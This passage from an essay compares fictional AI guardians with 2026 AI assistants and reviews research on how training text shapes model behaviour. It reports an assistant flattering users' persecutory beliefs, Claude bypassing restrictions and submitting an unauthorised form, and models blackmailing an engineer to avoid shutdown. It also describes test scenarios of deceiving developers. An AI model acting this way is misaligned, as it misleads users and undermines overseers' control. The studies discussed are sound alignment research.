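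In a second experiment, students circled any passage that rang false. The less absorbed students circled about ten on average, and the more absorbed about four. In a third experiment, some of the 274 students were told that the story was a doctor's dream, and even that had little effect. But about a third of those students later got the label wrong, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears.

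These three experiments showed only that absorption and belief go together. People who already thought the world was violent might have been more gripped by the murder. A smaller study was evidence against this, since fifty students' beliefs several weeks earlier didn't predict how absorbed they became. In a fourth experiment, Green and Brock used a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg, and told some readers to look for words too hard for a child of nine or ten. The task made these readers less absorbed, and they also held fewer of the beliefs about loyalty that the story implied.

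Later research mostly supports this. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness* notes that early studies conflicted, and that in some of them readers moved away from a story's message. But Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, cite a meta-analysis of seventy-six articles that found that more absorbed readers hold views closer to the story's. Warning readers does little to prevent this. In one experiment, Strange and Leung told readers that a story about a student leaving school was not typical, but the story still changed their ideas about why students leave. In another, Marsh and Fazio warned readers to expect errors, but some still wrote afterwards that St Petersburg was the capital of Russia.

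Stories aren't always more persuasive than other methods. According to Green and Appel, one meta-analysis found that statistics influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, though stories had more influence on their intentions. They also report Krause and Rucker's finding that stories reduce people's attention to arguments. A story therefore helps most when the argument is weak, and may make a strong argument less persuasive.

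People may be especially easy to sway on the subject of machine guardians. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested AI-assisted stories that made distant policy risks feel closer. Feeling closer to the risk was associated with a larger difference in attitudes to satellites than in attitudes to science funding, perhaps because people had more settled views about funding. Few people have a settled view about whether a kind machine should run their lives, so a single well-written story could strongly influence their view.

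### What readers can learn

In an exchange quoted in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson says that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can shift those beliefs by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He would therefore rather read philosophers who argue openly.

Yudkowsky replies that fiction communicates experience, which no list of propositions can do. He thinks that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel against slavery, was a valid argument as well as a powerful one, because sympathy for other people is part of human morality. He adds that it is easier to assert that slavery is good for slaves than to write a believable story in which it is. But Southern writers did try to write such stories. Mary Eastman's *Aunt Phillis's Cabin* (1852) portrayed contented slaves under kind masters, and many people bought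 copies. Readers who had never met a slave could not tell from the two novels alone which was closer to the truth.

Stories also convey large numbers poorly, as Yudkowsky points out in the same essay. Stuart Armstrong wrote a short story about a torture victim to argue that nothing could outweigh such suffering, not even sparing an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky answered that a fair reply would need an equally large number of stories about dust. "With Folded Hands" has the same imbalance. It follows one unhappy family for dozens of pages, while the people the humanoids have saved from war barely appear.

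Currie (1996), in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction*, asks how anyone can learn from stories that are mostly false. He says that learning from fiction doesn't mean believing its false information, though Marsh and Fazio's readers evidently believed some. Martha Nussbaum thinks novels are uniquely suited to showing that people value many different things, according to *value of fiction* (2009). *Brave New World* does this well, since poetry, solitude and comfort each matter to some character and nobody can have all of them. *Cracks in the glass* begins with a beginner who watches champion skiers but can't see what they are doing because they move too fast. An expert could slow down a video and point out the technique, and a novelist can slow down a decision in much the same way. However, the skier can then test the advice on a slope, while readers can't test what a story suggests about living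 with the humanoids.

Another philosopher, Catherine Elgin, compares fiction to a laboratory experiment. A chemist purifies a sample to make one property stand out, and a novelist arranges a plot to bring out a feature that everyday life obscures. Unlike a chemist, a novelist decides the outcome, but she doesn't decide how readers will respond, and their response sometimes surprises her. Yudkowsky was shocked when people defended his failed utopia. He learned something about his readers from this, though not about utopia.

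Dennett's advice makes fiction more useful as an experiment. He calls thought experiments "intuition pumps" and tells readers to turn the knobs, which means changing a story's details one after another to see whether the intuition still holds. He changed one detail in the story of Mary when he added the blue banana.

### Recurring hopes and fears

If many authors return to the same fear, that may say more about what people value than any one of them could. For a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

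- Much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity or humanity.
- A life without work, and becoming useless.
- Having one's desires fulfilled, and people no longer needing one another.
- Power over others, and machines that turn on their makers.

In each pair, the hope becomes a fear when people lose control of the machine. The first three fears can come true even if the machine works perfectly, and they fit *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, "With Folded Hands" and "Failed Utopia #4-2" closely.

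Cave and Dihal also surveyed the British public with Kate Coughlan. According to the summary in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), these ideas often made people anxious, and only two of the eight emphasised benefits over risks. One of those two was the hope that AI would make life easier. The paper also reports that most people worry more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs than about human extinction.

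The agreement between authors is weaker evidence than it appears, because they read one another, so their stories are not independent observations. Williams borrowed Asimov's laws, Yudkowsky wrote about Banks, and Armstrong drew on Yudkowsky.

### Seven guardians and five questions

The table puts the five questions from the beginning to the main cases.

| Guardian | Right about people's interests? | Consent? | Exit? | Alters minds? | Can anyone correct it? |
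|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About danger, but not about which risks are worth taking | No, beyond a free trial | No | Yes, by surgery and drugs | No |
| Prime Intellect | About injury; disputed about death | No | No | Only on request | Only by persuading it |
| World State | About comfort, but not understanding | No | Only if the Controllers send them to an island | Yes, from the embryo onwards | Only the Controllers |
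| Experience machine (1974) | It delivers what the user chose | Yes | Every two years | It hides where she is, as agreed | She chooses each new programme |
| Whispering earring | Always, about happiness | Yes, after a warning | Yes, but it gets harder | Yes, her judgement withers | She can disobey it |
| AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" | About happiness, but not what matters more to people | No | Not for decades | No | A vote can end it but undoes nothing |
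| The Minds | Mostly | Most people are born into their care | Yes, without the technology | Rarely, though they designed the language | By votes that machines carry out |

Five yes-or-no questions allow thirty-two combinations of answers, and seven stories can cover at most seven of them. In six of the stories, consent and the freedom to leave are also either both present or both absent. Nobody gave meaningful consent to the humanoids, Prime Intellect, the World State or the AI that broke up Stephen's marriage, and nobody can freely leave them. The users of the earring and the experience machine did consent, and they can leave. So a reader who hates the first four and tolerates the other two can't tell from these stories whether she objects to the lack of consent or to the inability to leave.

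The Culture separates consent from the freedom to leave, because most citizens never chose to live there but anyone may go. Readers disagree about the Culture more than about the humanoids, which suggests that the freedom to leave matters a good deal. But the Minds are also witty and generous, and they let people take risks such as climbing mountains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being free to leave.

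### Changing "With Folded Hands" one feature at a time

A cleaner comparison keeps the same story and changes one feature at a time. Nobody seems to have tested such versions of "With Folded Hands" on readers, so the entries below are analysis, not data. They consider four moments in the plot under each of four changes.

| Change | Aurora's needles | Gay's violin | Sledge's operation | Underhill's lie on the way home |
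|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any adult can leave | She sends the humanoid away and keeps them | She still gives up | It doesn't happen | He has no need to lie |
| People can appeal to a human court | She gets them back if she wins | She still gives up | It doesn't happen if he can appeal first | He has no need to lie if complaining is safe |
| The humanoids give enjoyment its full weight | She keeps them | She probably still gives up | It still happens | He still has to lie |
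| The humanoids make mistakes | She still loses them | She might keep playing | It still happens, and may go wrong | He still has to lie |

Giving enjoyment its full weight would change the most pages. The doors would have knobs again, Frank would play football, and most of the petty cruelties in the middle of the story would disappear. But people still couldn't dismiss the humanoids, which could still operate on a man who tried to stop them. Many readers of this version might feel no horror until the hospital scene. This suggests that much of their reaction to the original is to the petty rules, and that a guardian with better judgement could keep all its power without frightening anyone.

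Making the humanoids fallible removes almost nothing from the story. It gives readers an ordinary reason to object, which is that the machines make mistakes, but a better machine would answer that objection. Gay might benefit, because she would have some hope of catching up with a teacher who plays wrong notes.

An appeal helps much more, particularly for Frank, who is too young to leave on his own. It helps less for people with unusual tastes. If the court follows public opinion and 60 per cent of people think archery is too dangerous, the archers lose every time. Their position would be irritating but not horrifying, like that of people who dislike an ordinary safety law.

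Being able to leave the machines or send them away removes the most horror, at least for adults. If Aurora could send the humanoid away the moment it reached for her needles, it would have to offer her something she wanted, as a product does. Underhill could say what he thinks in the car. But to leave, he would need a way to earn a living, since the humanoids have taken over his business, and a guarantee that they wouldn't operate on him first, because after the operation he wouldn't want to go. The longer he stayed, the less able he would be to manage alone, like someone who has worn the earring for years.

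None of the four changes reliably helps Gay, because the humanoids would still play better than she does even if they lived next door and never interfered with her. A reader troubled most by her loss isn't really objecting to paternalism.

Researchers could test this analysis by writing sixteen versions of the story, one for each combination of four features being present or absent. With fifty readers per version, or 800 in all, they could compare the 400 who read a version with a given feature to the 400 who read one without it. They should ask separately how well Aurora's life is going and whether the humanoids have any right to run it, since an exit might change the second answer more than the first. They would also have to measure how absorbed readers were, because a version in which Aurora sends the humanoid home on the first evening may seem less horrible partly for being duller.

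## How the AI assistants of 2026 compare with the machines in the stories

The humanoid in Aurora's kitchen is never wrong about danger and wants nothing except her safety. It belongs to a single system that looks after everybody. She can't send it away, and nobody can correct it. Her story is a warning about real machines only as far as they share these features. The closest real machines in late 2026 are AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They give advice on almost anything and increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks such as booking a hotel.

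### How far the stipulations hold

Assistants make mistakes, and a common one is agreeing with users who are wrong. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude's users by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes conversations with people who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude told them they were right, in words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users need their own judgement to catch an assistant's errors, so losing it would hurt them more than it hurt the earring's wearers, who prospered without it.

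An assistant serves businesses as well as its user. A company sells it, and another business may have put it on a website to sell something else, which makes it more like Manna than the earring. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says the company aims for benefit to users, not revenue or time spent on the site, but users largely can't check this. Assistants also sometimes disobey. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, though with minimal real-world impact.

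Several companies offer competing assistants, so no single guardian looks after everyone, and a user can ask two assistants the same question. But a few models advise a great many people. The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus, in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of pension plans that put people into index funds by default. These funds may suit most savers, but could make markets less stable if enough money goes into them. He also points out that models trained on the same data may behave alike, which makes a second opinion less useful. Two advisers that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time will both be wrong on about one question in 400 if their errors are independent, but on one in 20 if they make the same mistakes.

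An assistant is much easier to leave than the humanoids, because anyone can close the app. Some people would still find it hard. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who consulted Claude before almost every action and became distressed about message limits.

The company can also withdraw the assistant, whereas the humanoids promised to serve Underhill forever. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave anyone attached to that model about two weeks' notice. It later gave users of another model, o3, ninety days' notice.

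The main difference between real assistants and the guardians in fiction is that real assistants are easier for their makers to correct. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring tools had flagged more of the model's content. Sledge, who invented the humanoids in "With Folded Hands", couldn't withdraw them. Users have less control than makers. They can adjust ChatGPT's tone, warmth and use of emoji, whereas Vashti in "The Machine Stops" couldn't even change the size of her bed, but they have no vote on which model replaces the one they use.

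### What the developers' rules say

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude may voice concern but should generally lean towards their autonomy. In effect, this gives some weight to *v*, the value of a risky activity, which Sledge left out of the Prime Directive. A humanoid with this rule could have reminded Aurora that needles are sharp and then given them to her. It might still have kept her from driving, since a bad driver can kill other people.

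The constitution also discourages Claude from making people depend on it, but accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. Under this rule, the earring could have chosen a surgeon for Nadia, but it would have had to stop long before it was moving her muscles. But what she would endorse may change as she comes to depend on it. The rule protects her better if the assistant asks early whether she wants to rely on it, while she can still judge well.

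Under another passage, Claude should be wary of influencing anyone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This rule is close to Colburn's test for covert influence and would have stopped CelestAI from uploading a lonely man's only friend to weaken his resistance. OpenAI's rules would have stopped that upload too. In October 2025 the company added a section, "Respect real-world ties", that discourages anything that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

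OpenAI's rules for agents would have changed "Failed Utopia #4-2" the most. The company's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to clean up a computer desktop and deletes all the files, which is the kind of mistake the Outcome Pump makes. Under rules added in September 2025, an agent may do only what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should prefer reversible actions. Stephen never agreed to move to Mars, and the AI gave him no way back. The same rules would also have prevented Aurora's free trial from becoming more than a trial.

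ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, works in a similar way. An agent can find a sweater and take it to the checkout, but before it pays, the user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The approval step protects people from purchases they never wanted, though it does less for those who have stopped reading what they approve.

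Neither company leaves everything to the user. OpenAI is introducing software that estimates a user's age, and if the software isn't confident, ChatGPT applies its protections for under-18s. An adult treated as a child can appeal by proving her age, but she has to hand over personal information. Sledge faced the same problem of protecting children without treating everyone as a child, but his robots offered no appeal.

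The constitution also gives high priority to letting the proper people oversee and correct Claude. That priority would have changed the plot of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, in which the machine locks its creator, Lawrence, out of its controls. But Lawrence would have kept that control, and Caroline, who has to live in the world the machine runs, would still have had none. Millions of people who depend on an assistant are likewise exposed, in the way Pettit describes, to the power of a company that can change it, unless courts, regulators or competitors can check that power.

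None of these rules would have kept Gay playing the violin. The rules also describe what the companies intend, and their models may not follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* provides the most evidence about how people use such advice. It counts people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation scored highly if a user repeatedly asked Claude to judge whether her partner was a good man.

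The study used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Risk also varied widely by subject, with about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carrying at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

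Some users asked Claude to write every message in a courtship, and it told them which emoji to use and how many hours to wait before replying. One group of heavily dependent users asked for help with decisions as small as whether to shower or eat first. The earring reaches a similar stage when it chooses its wearer's breakfast, but many of these users were in distress and had little other support. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

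The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how many people were affected. If the risk were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of at least one severe case. But the risk is probably uneven, and a small number of people may have such conversations every day. In that case, fewer people would be affected, but each would be harmed much more.

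To find out what users thought of these conversations, the researchers studied more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. They approved less often than average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

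These ratings are a poor defence of an assistant, just as people's gratitude afterwards is a poor defence of a guardian's actions. They could also affect future models, because companies use people's preferences in training. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made little difference to how often the answer was disempowering. This suggests that the scoring neither encouraged nor discouraged the earring's kind of advice from Claude.

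Some of the approval may be deserved. A woman who describes being hit and asks whether her husband is abusive probably needs a plain yes, and a good friend would give her one. The study could count that answer as a risk to her judgement, though it also says safety should come first in a crisis. The researchers acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others. That would make the ratings less surprising, though some cases could still be harmful.

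### Skill after using AI

*Who's in Charge?* doesn't treat every lost skill as a loss of power. A sailor who has GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars and still go where she wants. Losing a skill matters more when people still need it, either because the device isn't always available or because they have to check its work.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

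That is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a margin of error from about two to about ten. The drop is surprisingly large given that the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so something other than lost skill may have contributed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also performed about 1,380 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

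Experiments that assign some people to use AI and others to work without it give better evidence about its effects. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked fifty-two programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who had an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did much better than people who had the assistant write everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

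Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but pupils who had used it did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had used neither version. The hinting version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not significantly lower exam scores.

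In one case, AI improved people's unaided work. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira et al., 2025), people who practised writing job application letters with AI put in less effort than people who practised alone, but wrote better letters on their own a day later. In a second experiment, just reading a letter written by AI helped as much, which suggests that people learned from seeing a good example.

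These results suggest that help does the least damage when people still have to think or can learn from what they are given, neither of which the earring allows. But the studies lasted between a few hours and a few months and tested technical skills with fairly clear standards. Nobody has yet followed people for ten years to see whether they get worse at choosing a job or a spouse.

### An adviser that asks questions

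Koralus's proposal is meant for such choices. He thinks people who refuse AI advice may be unable to cope with increasingly complicated decisions, but those who accept it may end up living by someone else's priorities. He is particularly worried about nudges, which influence people through the way a choice is presented without removing any options. Everyone can see and argue about a nudge such as a warning label on fizzy drinks, but if an AI nudges each person differently in thousands of decisions, people have no shared experience to complain about.

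Koralus takes a good philosophy tutor as his model. The tutor's opinions influence which questions she raises, but she isn't trying to pass them on. She makes sure the student has considered the important questions and can defend an answer. Koralus argues that a judgement can be a person's own even if someone else prompted it, as long as the prompting helps the person reach a view they would keep after considering further relevant questions.

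He gives the example of ordering dinner in a hurry. He would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same if he stopped to think. A banner announcing the most popular dish might make him order that instead, for fear of missing something. The banner takes away no options and may be accurate, but it leads him to a choice he wouldn't defend on reflection.

An assistant of this kind would need to know which questions matter to its user without asking her too many. Koralus also wants users to own and control their assistants and to have strong privacy, so that neither a company nor a government can quietly change which questions get asked. He proposes a design and reports no experiment, but researchers could test the main idea.

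Researchers could give people a difficult choice, such as whether to take a job abroad, and assign each person an assistant that recommends an answer, an assistant that only asks questions, or no assistant. An interviewer who didn't know which group a person was in would then raise ten more questions and record who changed their mind. If Koralus is right, people whose assistant only asked questions should change their minds less often. Stubborn people would also rarely change their minds, so one of the ten questions should reveal a serious mistake, such as a misread salary, that ought to change anyone's mind.

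A second measure would show how much the assistant's opinion influences the user's decision. The researchers could secretly make half of the assistants in each group favour the job and half oppose it. Suppose 70 per cent of people accept the job when a recommending assistant favours it and 40 per cent when one opposes it, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the difference is only 5 points with the questioning assistant, that assistant is leaving much more of the decision to the user. The researchers could also give everyone a new choice six months later, with no assistant, to see whether they had become better or worse at deciding.

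The second measure matters because questions can steer people too. An assistant that asks about loneliness abroad but never about the salary could talk most people out of the job without recommending anything. Koralus sees this danger and answers that the assistant must itself be trying to find the truth. But a user can't easily inspect an assistant's motives, whereas the experiment would detect the steering whatever the motive was.

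Koralus also wants assistants to compete in a market, partly on how well they suit the user. That could work against him, because users of Claude gave higher ratings to conversations in which they handed over their judgement. An assistant that answers a question with another question may lose customers to one that tells them what to do. OpenAI wants its models to "empower users to make their own best decisions", but someone who repeatedly asks for advice may prefer to be given a decision.

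## How the stories have influenced AI developers and AI models

Fiction can influence how companies build AI even if it is poor evidence about the future. Several leaders of these companies admire Banks's Culture novels, and the companies train their models on text that includes a lot of science fiction.

### Readers of Banks

Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018, and his rocket company lands its boosters on vessels named after Banks's starships. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told a space conference that the "utopian element" of Banks's Culture series was "incredibly compelling" to him, according to theGeek.games' *Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos Are All Fans of a Socialist Sci-Fi Saga*. He also planned to film the books. The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries* reports that only two of the 23 books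 Mark Zuckerberg recommended in 2015 were novels, and one was Banks's *The Player of Games*. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a meeting room named after Banks. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI reaches human-level general ability.

The stories' influence on AI developers is mostly a matter of taste, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses *The Player of Games* in an argument. He ends his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) with Gurgeh beating the emperor of Azad at a game designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition. In a passage quoted in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), he calls the Culture's values "a winning strategy" because they tend to bring everyone onto the same side.

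Gurgeh's victory isn't evidence for this, because Banks decided who won. The plot is also an awkward illustration, because Contact blackmailed Gurgeh into playing and hid its purpose from him. But Amodei's 14,000-word essay brings in the novel at the end and doesn't depend on it.

Continuations' *machina deus* argues that Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" reveals a deep longing to submit to gods. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei took his title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone. But Anthropic's rules tell Claude to let people oversee and correct it, which nobody can require of the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

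### The machines without the politics

Banks was a socialist. In a 2010 interview quoted in Deccan Herald's *elon musk is building a sci fi world*, he was astonished that anyone could read the novels as support for free-market libertarianism. He asked which bit of "not having private property and the absence of money" such readers had missed. Critics say similarly that Musk and Bezos like the ships and the clever machines but ignore the society that makes the technology attractive.

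The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* replies that the critics are the ones who are confused. A person can want Banks's abundance and disagree with him about how to reach it. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* reports that Musk has described himself as a socialist, though not the kind who moves resources from the most productive people to the least.

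Who owns a machine matters more than what it is called. Nobody owns a Mind, so no shareholder can tell it to keep passengers on board longer or sell them things, whereas a company that built an equally capable machine could tell it to do both.

Boucher and McAvan think the novels appeal to technology leaders mainly because of Special Circumstances, the secret service that does harm now for the sake of a greater good later. They suggest that people who expect AI to cause upheaval before it brings abundance can use this idea to justify the upheaval. They don't claim that the novels determine what anyone does. Their evidence is uneven. They list Sam Altman of OpenAI among Banks's declared admirers, but for him they cite only commentators who compare his company's vision to the Culture. Showing that a novel changed the design of an AI model is much harder than documenting that someone loves it.

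### How a model learns what an AI is like

Stories can influence AI models more directly through training text. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. To predict what a character will do, it has to learn what such characters are like, and many of the AIs in those documents are fictional. Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant, in a stage called post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the assistant is still something like a character in a story, and that post-training refines this character.

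Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. Claude continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a runaway AI's goal. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged an interest in paperclips, so Claude probably got the idea from the text it was first trained on. This doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers' prompt had already suggested that it had one.

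Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A description of how AIs behave can therefore lead a model to behave that way, even if its author meant it as a warning.

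### Decisions taken from science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether language models endorse the same decisions as fictional machines, as they would if they simply copied those machines. The researchers asked a language model to recall important decisions by AIs and robots in 824 works, mainly science fiction. From these decisions, the model wrote 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers, both good and bad. Three people then judged 264 answers to 51 of the questions, drawn from six works including *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and one of Asimov's robot stories. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

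The fictional machines' decisions matched the human judgements 21.2 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent with the best sets of written rules. One of those sets was Asimov's Three Laws after a round of automatic amendments. In Williams's novel, Prime Intellect follows the original Laws and rebuilds the universe without asking anyone, so a model with a high score might still try to take total care of people.

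The comparison makes Gemini look better than it should, because the fictional machines had to act, in plots that needed something to go wrong, while Gemini only had to say whether a suggested action was desirable. Guessing would have been right about half the time. When Gemini was given rules, it answered an easier question, whether the action broke them, and this may explain some of the improvement. Keeping only the cases on which all three people agreed also leaves in easy ones, such as launching nuclear missiles, and removes the ones that matter most here, where people might disagree, such as taking away a clumsy man's power tools.

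The researchers also had a model label why fictional machines made bad decisions. The most common label was misinterpreted instructions, at 14.8 per cent, just ahead of utilitarian calculation. Overprotection wasn't in the top ten. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to turn people into paperclips, because Gemini understands that nobody wants this, although the AI that took Stephen to Mars also understood him.

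### Changing what a model reads

A better way to measure how training text influences a model is to change the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high for one model and behaving well for the other.

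The researchers then described 4,174 situations and offered two actions in each. The bad action might involve deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The extra documents covered about two-thirds of these situations.

| What the model read | Bad choices in covered situations | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
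| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples made far more difference than bad ones, and more than removing the subject. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent is weak evidence that training a model on text about villains makes it behave like one. The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each model.

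### Stories written for the purpose

Aaron Silverbook, who runs the Hyperstition project, had AI write five thousand novels based on old plots. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, he describes a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil in the third act. Tice and colleagues tried training models on such stories, and on others about imaginary benevolent beings, but both worked much less well than their synthetic documents. They suggest this is because too much of a story is scenery and plot. The synthetic documents also resembled the test, which gave them an advantage.

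Silverbook's *special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* reports a mildly positive result for the benevolent beings. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings were always good, and that the model was one of them, seemed to work better than stories about them. Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction and proposed trying the equivalent of a television programme for toddlers.

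In tests published in 2025, models from Anthropic and other companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training. When that training didn't cover a situation, Claude apparently drew on what it had learned about AIs from the text it was trained on, most likely science fiction. The researchers therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an everyday but difficult conversation and explained its reasons.

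Stories may still not be the most efficient method. On a different set of tests, a small collection of conversations in which Claude advised someone facing an ethical dilemma reduced bad behaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know whether their stories needed any special content, or whether stories about any AI that was kind and ethical would have worked.

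Later results suggest that what a model learns this way can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the practice examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13 per cent, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

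In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents presented exploiting loopholes in training as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to stop a model that learned to exploit loopholes from becoming worse in other ways, but they failed. Anthropic found that the benefits of its documents survived further training, but this further training also rewarded good behaviour, whereas Baines and colleagues deliberately trained against what their model had read. Stories about kind AIs may therefore help only if a company's other training doesn't reward different behaviour.

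### Testing for too much help

Most of these studies compare hostile or deceitful AIs with helpful ones. A humanoid would fail some of the tests, because it won't let anyone switch it off. But an AI that obeyed its developers and quietly withheld things from users for their own good might pass nearly all of them. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* discusses removing "AI villain data" from training text, but a filter for villains could easily miss a robot that always speaks politely.

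Some researchers do address overprotection. *SIGMA* (2026) trains models on a specification under which they explain risks and then respect the person's choice. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) includes a test for overprotection, manipulative care and dependence on reassurance. Anthropic's stories follow a constitution that promotes autonomy, so some of them may show an AI accepting a person's risky choice. These examples don't establish what a model learns from stories about guardians.

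An experiment could find out by training copies of one model on five sets of 12,000 stories, matched for length and style:

- An AI warns people about risks, then helps them do what they have chosen.
- A kind AI takes over people's decisions, and everyone prospers.
- The same AI takes over, but the narrator treats it as a loss, as Williams did.
- An AI is hostile.
- The stories contain no AI.

The researchers should also write each set as articles, since articles have worked better than stories, and repeat every training run a few times to see how much the results vary by chance. All the models would then get the same post-training.

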